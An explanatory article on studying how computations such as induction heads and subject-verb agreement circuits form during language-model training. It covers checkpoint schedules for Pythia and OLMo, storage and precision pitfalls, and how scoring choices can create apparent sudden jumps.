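# Tracking how computations form inside language models during training: checkpoints, attention-head importance and phase changes

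## Attention heads, checkpoints and what it means for a computation to emerge

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Before training, the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, are random and its predictions are useless. During training, the network processes a large body of text in batches. After each batch, which counts as one step, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens that actually came next become slightly more probable. People design this procedure but do not specify what the network learns from it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

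Mechanistic interpretability researchers use a model's weights and activations (the values inside the network as it runs) to try to work out what computations it has learned. Most of this work is on a single finished model. Developers can also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at known points during training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can study when a computation first appears, which components perform it, and whether the same components still perform it later.

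### Why study training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that a science of AI has to explain the process. Their complaint is that developers mostly repair unwanted behaviour after training, and rarely ask why it developed. They propose three abilities as marks of progress, each harder than the one before:

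- **Predict.** Forecast a property of the model before the run ends, and ideally before it starts. Laboratories can already do this for loss, the overall measure of prediction error.
- **Intervene.** Notice that a run is heading somewhere bad and redirect it, for instance by changing the data mixture while a bias is still forming.
- **Design.** Choose a property in advance and build a training procedure that reliably produces it.

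They add that someone could fit a curve to past runs and predict well, yet still not know what drives the result. So they treat these abilities as necessary for understanding, but not as proof of it.

Biderman and colleagues give an example of how a finished model can mislead researchers. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single class, and researchers thought these neurons were promising units for explaining the models. Later experiments found that such neurons hurt performance, and a study of training then showed that they are left over from an early stage. Biderman and colleagues also address the objection that safety teams cannot wait for theory. They grant that short-term repairs are often necessary and want the study of training to supplement them. In their position paper, they describe progress so far as uneven. They count work on how circuits form among the most promising,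 but note that most circuit studies look at one model and often at one checkpoint.

### From tokens to a prediction

The loss on a token is −ln *p*, measured in nats, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model that spreads probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. When average loss falls by 1 nat, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens rises by a factor of about 2.7.

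The network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Researchers often use this logit difference to compare two specific answers. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" measures how probable "are" is relative to "is", regardless of the rest of the vocabulary.

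*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the usual vocabulary for what happens between the input and the logits in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. The network holds a vector at every token position, which in the open model Pythia-1B is a list of 2,048 numbers. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned code for that token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some component cancels it. At the end, the unembedding matrix, or readout, has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final vector.

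A typical layer consists of an MLP, which works on each position separately, and a set of attention heads, which are the only components that move information between positions. Pythia-1B has 16 layers with eight heads each.

A head's reading and its writing are separate operations. For reading, the head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the vector at each available position (the current one and all earlier ones) by another matrix to get a key. The dot product of query and key gives each position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Those weights are the attention pattern. For writing, the head turns each source vector into a value with a third matrix, averages the values using the attention weights, and passes the average through an output matrix into the residual stream. In symbols, the head adds

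W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

at position *i*, where xⱼ is the vector at position *j*, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. The pattern A fixes where information comes from. The product of W_O and W_V fixes what arrives and what effect it has. Nothing in the architecture forces the two to develop together, so a head can attend to exactly the right token and write nothing useful about it.

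### The induction circuit on one sentence

Suppose a model is given the text "Mr Dursley locked the door, and Mrs Durs" and splits the name into two tokens, "Durs" and "ley". The name is new to the model, so nothing in its training data links the two tokens. The next token should be "ley", and two heads in different layers can produce that answer.

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends one position back, to "Durs", and writes the identity of "Durs" into the residual stream. That position now holds two facts in separate directions: its own token is "ley", and the token before it was "Durs".
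2. At the second "Durs", an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from the directions in which the previous-token head wrote, so each key encodes the token *before* its position. The query for "Durs" matches the key at the first "ley", and the attention goes there.
3. The induction head's value and output matrices copy the identity of the attended token, which raises the logit of "ley".

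Elhage and colleagues call the link between the heads K-composition because the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output. In the circuit they analyzed, the induction head does all the matching needed to find the earlier occurrence. The teaching page *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) instead assigns this job to the previous-token head.

Their evidence came from a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They used the weights to measure how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. A software bug caused errors in the first published diagram of these measurements, which they later corrected. Their behavioural test is easier to trust, because the induction heads still attended to the right places in a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics could not help. A separate experiment in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026),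 a minimal benchmark for studying induction, found the same layer order. A small model's first-layer heads became previous-token heads and its second-layer heads became induction heads, at the same time as a drop in the loss.

When the current token has no earlier occurrence, the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' model attended to the special token at the start of the text and did nothing. The value vectors at such resting positions are small, so a large attention weight there moves almost no information. (A head that puts most of its attention on the first token whatever the text says is an attention sink.)

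The weights of larger models are much harder to trace, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the attended token's logit (copying). Olsson and colleagues also found that such heads form abruptly, early in training. A head that passes this test does not necessarily use the circuit above. Elhage and colleagues point out that models whose residual stream carries position information can build induction heads with a second algorithm.

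### Why one layer is not enough

Without the previous-token head, the key at the first "ley" can encode only that token and its position, not the fact that "Durs" came before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains the general case. In a text of the form A, B, …, A, the token B and the second A share no information at the start, so one layer has to link them before another can use the link. In that work, two layers with one head each were enough for the copying task.

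Elhage and colleagues show that one-layer models learn skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if this token appeared earlier and that token is current, raise the probability of a third". With such a rule, a head can copy "ley" after "Durs", but only if the training data have already made that pairing plausible. Some heads also imitate induction in a special case. " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but "Ralph" without it splits into "R" and "alph", so a head at "R" can attend back to " Ralph" and promote "alph". The rules also interfere with one another. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because separate matrices determine which token the head attends to and how that token affects the output.

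This is mostly a limit on what one layer can compute, rather than on what training finds. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) uses communication complexity, the theory of how many bits two parties must exchange when each holds part of a problem, to prove that one layer must be exponentially larger than two layers to do the task. For texts of length *n*, two layers can do it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector width and numerical precision that grows only as the logarithm of *n*. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the size of a single layer would have to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. These results don't rule out a very large single layer, but no single layer of realistic size could do the task.

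### Four events that "emergence" can name

Someone with checkpoints from every few hundred steps of a training run could date the emergence of induction by at least four events.

| Event | What a researcher does at each checkpoint | In the Dursley sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | Trains a simple classifier on the activations | The classifier recovers, from the vector at the first "ley", that "Durs" came before |
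| The attention pattern exists | Records where each head attends | A head attends from the second "Durs" to the first "ley" |
| The output depends on the component | Removes or replaces the head's output | The logit of "ley" falls without that head |
| The behaviour is visible | Scores the model's answers | The model ranks "ley" first |

These events can occur thousands of training steps apart and in different orders, so a reported time of emergence means little unless it is clear which event it refers to.

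**Decodability** is usually tested with a linear probe, which looks for a direction in the activations that separates the possible answers. It can appear very early in training. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added an artificial disturbance to the activations of one sentence out of nine and tested whether that sentence could be identified. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe on the open model OLMo 3 32B identified it 98.3% of the time. The model itself, when asked in its prompt, scored 11.1%, which is chance, and reached 89.6% by the end of base training. But the probe already scored 37.2% on the *untrained* network, against 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Random weights preserve a good deal of information, so a probe result should be compared with the result at step 0. The task is also artificial, and Rubin and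 colleagues picked the main setting after looking at many. With the disturbance at a different layer, the finished model's own score was only 37.7%.

A probe may also decode information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features and compared those that only the probe relied on with those that both the probe and the model relied on. Removing the probe-only features disrupted the probe but didn't change the model's behaviour, whereas the model's output flipped far more often when the shared features were removed.

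**An attention pattern** is closer to the mechanism, but it shows only where a head reads from, not what it writes. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) compares ordinary training with HAPAX, a variant meant to discourage copying. The ordinary model had 12 heads out of 128 with prefix-matching scores above 80%, and the HAPAX models had one. Many of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX models attended to the token that induction would copy but increasingly failed to promote it at the output. A study that used attention alone to date the formation of induction heads would have counted some of these as induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also found that a score built only on prefix matching was worse at finding the training examples that promote induction heads than a score that also covered the value and output matrices.

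Showing **dependence**, meaning that a model's output relies on a component, requires an intervention. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia models choose between singular and plural verbs. They call a component necessary if the preference for the right verb vanishes when they replace the component's activations with an average. They call it sufficient if activations taken from a matching sentence with the opposite subject ("key" for "keys") shift the preference to the other verb. Through step 512 of 143,000, no model reached even 2% accuracy on a strict test that requires both verbs of a pair to be right. By step 2,000, median accuracy over ten runs of Pythia-410M was 96.9%. In Pythia-1B, two heads controlled the behaviour early on and a different one did so later, while accuracy stayed high. The output came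 to depend on the later head only after the behaviour had appeared, so testing only the finished model would have singled out a head that had no part in the behaviour's first appearance.

**Visible behaviour** looks like the safest thing to date, but it passes through the readout, which is itself still learning. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write the change in a token's logit between two checkpoints as

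Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

where *h* is the final hidden vector and *w* is the token's row in the readout. The logit alone cannot show which term moved. On simple verb agreement in Pythia-6.9B, a probe was near its ceiling by step 512 while the model's own choice was still at chance. An immature readout cannot be the whole explanation there, since readouts borrowed from other intermediate checkpoints did no better. For next-token prediction in general the lag is plain: decoding the step-256 vectors of Pythia-1B with the step-1,000 readout cut the loss by 1.50 nats.

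He and colleagues then trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The faster the readout learned, the sooner the model's answers caught up with the probe, though the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. They ran each condition only once. The readout also holds about 42% of the parameters at that size, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may well be weaker in larger models. The result is still a reason to distrust small differences between dates measured from behaviour in the first percent or so of training.

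Even with the readout settled, the date depends on how the researcher scores the answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example in which the correct label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model always gives label 0 a logit of 0, and it gives label 1 a logit of −2 when the correct label is 0 and −1 when it is 1. It therefore always answers 0 and is right half the time. The two logits still identify the correct label every time, which a researcher would see by recording the logit difference instead of the top answer. If the researcher recorded only the top answer, the model would seem to lose the information on the way to the output, because a probe on its activations would correctly label every case the model gets wrong.

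## Choosing a model and saving its checkpoints

The saved checkpoints limit how precisely a researcher can date any of these four events. If a head does nothing useful at step 1,000 and works at step 2,000, with no checkpoints saved in between, the researcher can tell only that it changed somewhere between those steps. Recovering a missing checkpoint requires training again, so it is worth thinking about the model and the saving schedule at the start.

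### Released checkpoints or a new run

Researchers usually start with Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Using released checkpoints avoids the expense of training, and other people can check a result on the same files. Few university groups could train the larger models themselves. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report in *Pythia* that their 12-billion-parameter model took 72,300 A100 GPU-hours to train and their 160-million-parameter model took 1,030. The drawback is that researchers who use these checkpoints can't choose the data, the learning rate or the saving schedule.

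A new run needs less computing time than those totals suggest, because many of the changes people study happen early in training. At the same throughput, the first 3,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps would take about 22 GPU-hours at 160 million parameters, 100 at 1 billion and 1,500 at 12 billion. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, follows a schedule planned for the whole run, so a researcher reproducing the start of a Pythia run has to set the schedule for 143,000 steps and stop at 3,000. If the schedule were set for 3,000 steps, the rate would be near its minimum by the end.

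The model must also be large enough to do the task. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks and left out every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because they performed so poorly. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller models got worse late in training, with accuracy falling between roughly step 10,000 and step 100,000 at every size tested except the largest, 410 million parameters. If a computation weakens late in the training of a 70-million-parameter model, the cause may be the model's size.

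For most questions, it makes sense to search the released checkpoints first to find roughly when the change happens, and then retrain a small model to study that part of training closely.

### What the public suites contain

Every Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: step 0 (the random initial weights), steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps to 143,000. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens. EleutherAI's *pythia 70m*, a model card on the hosting site Hugging Face, lists the checkpoints as branches, or named versions, of each model's repository. EleutherAI trained each of the eight original sizes twice, once on a large English text collection called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. That copy holds 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it begin a second pass at about step 98,700. A change in these models just after that point could come from repeated text.

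PolyPythias adds training runs with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the existing runs, there are ten runs per size, all saved on the 154-checkpoint schedule.

The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, were trained on far more text, but their public checkpoints start later. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found no checkpoints before 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and none before 20 billion for OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on any one token. For the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, used checkpoints starting at step 1,000, or about 4 billion tokens. They also had OLMo-3's step 0, but note that its developers released no checkpoints from the period just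 after it. In Pythia, preferences for correct word forms start to develop before 100 million tokens, so the onset falls entirely within this gap.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per step | Earliest checkpoint after step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | 300 billion | 2.1 million | Step 1 (2.1 million tokens) |
| GPT-2 small, Stanford runs | 209 billion | 0.5 million | Step 10 (5 million) |
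| OLMo 1B (0724) | 3.0 trillion | 2.1 million | Step 1,000 (2 billion) |
| OLMo-2 7B | About 4 trillion | About 4 million | Step 1,000 (about 4 billion) |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.9 trillion | 4.2 million | Step 1,000 (about 4 billion) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5.1 trillion | 4.2 million | Step 5,000 (20 billion) |

The rows for GPT-2, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 give the earliest checkpoints that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used, and the repositories may hold others. Released checkpoints can also change. EleutherAI overwrote the first public version of Pythia with retrained models on 31 March 2023, so the same code now loads different weights for a given step than it did before that date. A researcher should list a repository's branches before planning a study and report the exact version used.

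A study can miss early changes if its first checkpoint comes too late. Xu dates OLMoE's induction heads to 20 billion tokens, but that is the first available checkpoint, so the heads had formed by then and there is no way to tell how much earlier. He et al. described the readout of Pythia-1B as a set of features, each a direction shared by a group of tokens, and classed 24% of the features as peaking early and then fading. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%.

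### Even, logarithmic and adaptive schedules

An **even** schedule puts the same number of steps between checkpoints, which suits slow changes late in training. Liu and colleagues took about 20 checkpoints across the first trillion tokens of each model's training, where the run was that long. That works out to one every 50 billion tokens or so, although they give the spacing as 20 billion. This may be enough to show the rough order in which models learn tasks, but it would be useless for studying how induction heads form, because the whole change could fit many times over into the first gap.

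With a logarithmic schedule, the ratio between the step numbers of neighbouring checkpoints is constant. If a run saves at powers of two, each gap is as long as all the training before it, so the researcher can date any change to within a factor of two.

Pythia combines the two schedules, and its coverage is weakest where they meet. The step numbers of neighbouring checkpoints differ by a factor of 1.5 to 2 between steps 512 and 3,000, but by only 1% at step 100,000. A lot happens in that early range. For example, He and colleagues found that Pythia's readout reorganizes between about steps 512 and 1,600. A constant ratio of 1.1 between checkpoints would date every change to within about 10% and need only about 125 checkpoints for the whole run, compared with Pythia's 154, but it would leave gaps of about 13,000 steps at the end.

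A stepped schedule is an easy approximation. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the rules for a contest in training models on about as much text as a person encounters. Entrants must save a checkpoint every million words up to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million. The larger tracks also require one every 100 million words up to a billion, for a total of 28. Because the schedule counts words, models with different tokenizers and batch sizes have checkpoints after the same amount of text.

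Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained their own model and also saved checkpoints densely at first and sparsely later, to limit storage. The first three checkpoints were at steps 100, 350 and 1,250. They then looked for when the model began to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. One of their two methods gave exactly step 350 for about ten sentence types, but because of the gaps between checkpoints, the separation could have begun anywhere between steps 100 and 1,250.

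An **adaptive** schedule saves more often when the model is changing. The training program can run a quick test, such as prefix matching on repeated random tokens, every few steps and save whenever the score moves quickly. The score will only move after a change has begun, so the program should keep the last twenty or so checkpoints in temporary storage and delete them only if nothing happens. The schedule will also miss any change that the test does not measure. A safer method is to train once with coarse saving to find where the change occurs, then train again with dense saving around those steps. Released checkpoints can replace the first run.

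### One checkpoint inside the window

Suppose the change of interest falls between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues cite the lower figure as the point where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. In Pythia's steps, the window runs from

2,500,000,000 / 2,097,152 ≈ 1,190 to 5,000,000,000 / 2,097,152 ≈ 2,380.

The nearby released checkpoints are at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so only one falls inside the window. If a head's score is low at the first, middling at the second and high at the third, it could have risen steadily, made a single jump that was half finished at step 2,000, or made two jumps with a pause between them. Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps would put 24 in the window and could distinguish these cases.

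Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used a separate training rerun of Pythia-160M with a checkpoint every 50 steps around an early dip in accuracy. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850 in the rerun and at step 2,000 in the released run. These results are compatible because the released checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a minimum at step 2,000 only places the bottom of a single dip between steps 1,000 and 3,000. But the released model may have reached its minimum at a different step from the rerun, since they are separate training runs.

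Stanford's GPT-2 runs are another source of more closely spaced checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues count about 600 checkpoints for each of ten runs, while Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found intermediate checkpoints only for the five small ones. Even if the 600 were evenly spaced, about 350 million tokens apart, seven would fall in a window of this width.

### How much storage it takes

A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so the weights of a model with 160 million parameters take

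160,000,000 × 4 bytes = 0.64 GB.

Adam, the optimizer used to train Pythia, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Storing each average at 32 bits brings the total to 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.92 GB.

| Schedule for 143,000 steps | Checkpoints | Weights only | With optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 143,001 | 92 TB | 275 TB |
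| Every 50 steps | 2,861 | 1.8 TB | 5.5 TB |
| Pythia's schedule | 154 | 99 GB | 296 GB |
| Step 0 and powers of two | 19 | 12 GB | 36 GB |
| Every 50 steps, from 1,000 to 3,000 only | 41 | 26 GB | 79 GB |

A researcher needs only the weights to analyze a checkpoint, but also needs the optimizer state to continue training from it. Without the running averages stored in that state, the first updates will differ from those of the original run. A sensible compromise is to save the weights at every checkpoint and the optimizer state at about every tenth one. A researcher who later finds an interesting change between two checkpoints can then restart from the last checkpoint before it that has the optimizer state, and save more often.

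This may already be possible for Pythia-1B. An unofficial copy of EleutherAI's model card *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* describes full training checkpoints, including optimizer states, at the same 154 steps. A researcher should confirm that the files exist before relying on them. If they do, training from step 1,000 to step 3,000 would take about 70 GPU-hours, and the released checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000 would show whether the restarted run had followed the original.

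### What else to save

A folder of weights is hard to interpret without the conditions that produced it. At a minimum, a run should keep:

- **The data order.** The same documents are not enough. EleutherAI's training code shuffles documents and then packs them into sequences of fixed length, so van der Wal and colleagues' new seeds produced different sequences, beyond any change in their order. They released the packed data for each seed. For the original Pythia runs, EleutherAI provides a script that reconstructs every batch.
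- **The seeds.** Separate seeds for the initial weights and the data let a later study change one and hold the other fixed.
- **The learning-rate schedule.** This includes the peak rate, the length of the initial rise, the planned length of the run and the final rate. In the first version of Pythia, the rate fell to zero for the two largest models and to 10% of its peak for the others, until EleutherAI noticed and retrained them.
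- **The code version, the full configuration and the numerical precision.** Between its two versions of Pythia, EleutherAI also changed the software that computes attention.
- **The number of tokens seen**, next to the step number.

### When a wide gap looks like a sharp change

Xu studied three models with around a billion active parameters each. In one of them, OLMo 1B, the share of attention-sink heads rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at the next checkpoint, at 264 billion. The gap between these checkpoints is about half as long as Pythia's entire training run, so a slow, steady rise would give the same two numbers as the sharp phase transition the paper describes.

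Two neighbouring checkpoints give only an upper limit on how long a change took. They can show that it took at most 147 billion tokens, but showing that it was sudden requires several checkpoints saved during the change. Xu picked ten checkpoints per model from the public releases, so the obvious next step is to look for others between OLMo's steps 56,000 and 126,000.

A logarithmic axis makes this worse because it puts 117 and 264 billion close together, so the line between them looks steep. On a linear axis, the gap between them would take up about 5% of the run. Marking every checkpoint with a dot at least shows the reader where the line is a guess.

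### Steps, tokens and percentages

The number of tokens per training step varies between models. By step 5,000, GPT-2 in the Stanford runs had processed about 2.6 billion tokens, Pythia and OLMo 1B about 10 billion, and OLMoE about 20 billion. The number also varies between versions of Pythia. EleutherAI trained the first versions of the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models with about 4 million tokens per step, twice the present figure, so the same step number meant twice as much text.

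Comparing models by percentage of training can also be misleading. Three billion tokens is 1% of Pythia's run and 0.1% of OLMo 1B's, so if the same type of head formed after 3 billion tokens in both, it would seem to form ten times earlier in OLMo 1B.

Tokens are the best default unit for comparing models, though the number of updates can matter too. Doubling the batch size halves the number of updates needed to process the same text, and it isn't obvious in advance whether a given change depends on tokens or updates. Reporting both is useful, as is recalculating any figure taken from elsewhere. For instance, Xu's table lists Pythia's step 64 as 67 million tokens, half the correct 134 million.

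### Half precision at early checkpoints

Researchers often load models in 16-bit numbers to save memory. The common fp16 format cannot distinguish positive numbers below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ from zero. Xu scored heads by dividing their attention to a position of interest by their baseline attention elsewhere. At Pythia-1B's earliest checkpoints, the baseline values were too small for fp16, so the ratios were undefined. Xu therefore ran Pythia's early checkpoints in 32 bits.

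Saving checkpoints in 16 bits can erase the first updates. Pythia-160M's learning rate rises to a peak of 6 × 10⁻⁴ over 1,430 steps. If the rise is linear, the rate at step 1 is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and Adam's first update moves each weight by roughly that amount. Near a typical weight of 0.02, neighbouring fp16 numbers are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ apart, some 36 times the size of that update, so the weight would look unchanged in the saved copy. Loading the file in 32 bits afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits, so a new run should save its early checkpoints in 32 bits, and anyone comparing downloaded checkpoints should check their format first.

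### Learning-rate effects and single seeds

The initial climb of the learning rate is called warmup. In Pythia it ends at step 1,430, or 3.0 billion tokens, which is inside the window in the example above. A head might form in that window because the model has seen enough text, or because the updates have just reached full size. The PolyPythias runs use different seeds but the same warmup, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

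The direct test is to train again with a different warmup and see whether the timing changes. He and colleagues did this for the readout in a model of 31 million parameters. When they halved the warmup to 715 steps, the median readout feature still peaked at step 64. I consider this weak evidence because the saved steps were so far apart. Quadrupling the readout's own learning rate had moved the peak by just one checkpoint, from step 64 to step 32. Halving the warmup only doubles the early learning rate, so its effect could easily fall between two checkpoints. The test also didn't cover attention heads.

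More seeds do help show whether a run is typical. Of the ten Pythia-410M runs that van der Wal and colleagues compared, two were outliers with sudden spikes in their loss. Someone studying only one of those two could have mistaken something peculiar to that run for a normal stage of learning. Extra seeds take relatively little compute if the changes being studied happen early. Training a 160-million-parameter model ten times to step 3,000 would take about 220 GPU-hours, roughly a fifth of the GPU time for one full run. Saving the weights every 50 steps from step 1,000 would take about 260 GB for all ten runs.

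## Dating the appearance of a behaviour

Once the checkpoints are saved, a researcher needs a test set, a score, and a rule for dating the behaviour from the scores. It is best to choose all three before plotting anything, because someone who tries enough tests and thresholds will find a sudden change somewhere.

### Building the test set

Every checkpoint should get the same prompts, so that a change in the score can only come from a change in the model. The prompts should also rule out easier ways of getting the right answer.

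**Repeated random tokens** test for induction. The researcher draws perhaps 50 tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeats them in the same order. If the vocabulary has 50,000 equally likely tokens, no model can have an expected average loss below 10.8 nats on the first copy. A much lower loss on the second copy must come from using the first. Recording both losses as well as the difference is useful because training on real text pushes the loss on the first copy above 10.8, so the difference can grow even when the loss on the second copy hasn't changed.

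**Minimal pairs** are sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", where the correct next word changes from "is" to "are". The test set needs both members of each pair, because a model that has learned only that "is" is the more common word will get every singular sentence right. On a set with mostly singular subjects, it would appear to have learned subject-verb agreement.

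Templates produce many prompts from one pattern. A common pattern for the task called indirect object identification is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Half of the prompts should swap the order of the first two names, since otherwise a model that always picks the first name would pass. Each name should be a single token. The researcher should choose the wording and the pass mark with one list of names, then measure with a second list. This keeps the test from being tuned to a few convenient names, although with a released model both lists will probably have appeared in the training data.

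The date at which a behaviour appears can also depend on the prompt used to test for it. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) dated behaviours in Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters using a single prompt per task, because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different training steps. Two different copying prompts in Pythia-410M had about six of their 16 most influential heads in common, compared with one or two expected by chance. The model therefore handles the two prompts in partly the same way, but a date taken from one prompt may still reflect something peculiar to that prompt. Dating each prompt separately and reporting the spread would avoid both mixing different dates together and relying on a single prompt.

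### What to record at each checkpoint

The table follows one prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", through four checkpoints. The numbers are invented.

| Checkpoint | Probability of "are" | Probability of "is" | Loss on "are" | Logit difference | Prefers "are"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.004 | 6.9 | −1.4 | No |
| B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.9 | −0.4 | No |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.4 | Yes |
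| D | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 2.1 | Yes |

Accuracy changes only once, between B and C, though the logit difference rises throughout. The loss falls by 3 nats between A and B, while the model still gives the wrong verb a higher probability. Most of that fall comes from learning that a verb is likely in this position, which is unrelated to agreement. The logit difference excludes that part, but it can rise either because the logit for "are" went up or because the logit for "is" went down.

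Each quantity leaves something out, so it makes sense to save the logits and log-probabilities of both answers for every prompt and compute the other quantities from them. A researcher who saves only the average accuracy will have to rerun every checkpoint to compute the others.

### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

The argument about sudden jumps began with comparisons between models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the answers.

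Suppose that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability *p* of getting each token right then rises smoothly. If an answer has *L* tokens and the score requires all of them to be right, the chance of success is about *p* to the power *L*. (This treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false.) For a five-token answer:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected number of wrong tokens |
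|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

As *p* goes from 0.2 to 0.5, the model improves a lot, but exact match barely changes. Exact match then rises steeply as *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.95. A small test set makes the early part look even flatter. With 20 questions, a model at *p* = 0.5 has a 53% chance of getting no exact matches, in which case the researcher would record its accuracy as zero.

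Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. Exact-match accuracy on four- and five-digit answers seemed to jump with model size. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to give the right answer, improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. They also found that more than 92% of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, relied on either exact match or whether the top-ranked multiple-choice option was right. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. They also produced jumps deliberately in image classifiers that improved smoothly with size. These classifiers seemed to acquire an ability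 suddenly when the test required them to get several images in a row right.

The mathematics doesn't depend on the horizontal axis being model size, so the same thing can happen across checkpoints. The 92% figure describes claims about model size, so it can't be used to estimate how many jumps during training are artefacts. Schaeffer and colleagues also say they are not ruling out real emergent abilities. A jump in exact match is a real improvement for a user who needs the whole answer to be right, but it doesn't show that something inside the model changed suddenly.

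### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Other researchers have looked for jumps in scores that have no pass mark. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese respectively. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all stayed flat until training loss fell below a certain value, then improved. This is good evidence that the jump is not purely a scoring artefact, but it only shows that the change is sharp relative to loss. Loss falls slowly late in training, so the change could still take many steps.

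Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability of the right token in Pythia stayed very small and then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints. This evidence of a sudden change is weakened because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, and because probability is a continuous but S-shaped function of the logits. If only two answers are plausible and the logit difference rises at a constant rate from −6 to 6, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.2% to 99.8%, with about three quarters of that rise in the middle third of the period. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would be invisible on an ordinary probability plot. It makes sense to plot log-probability or the logit difference as well, and to call a change sudden only if it is sudden there too.

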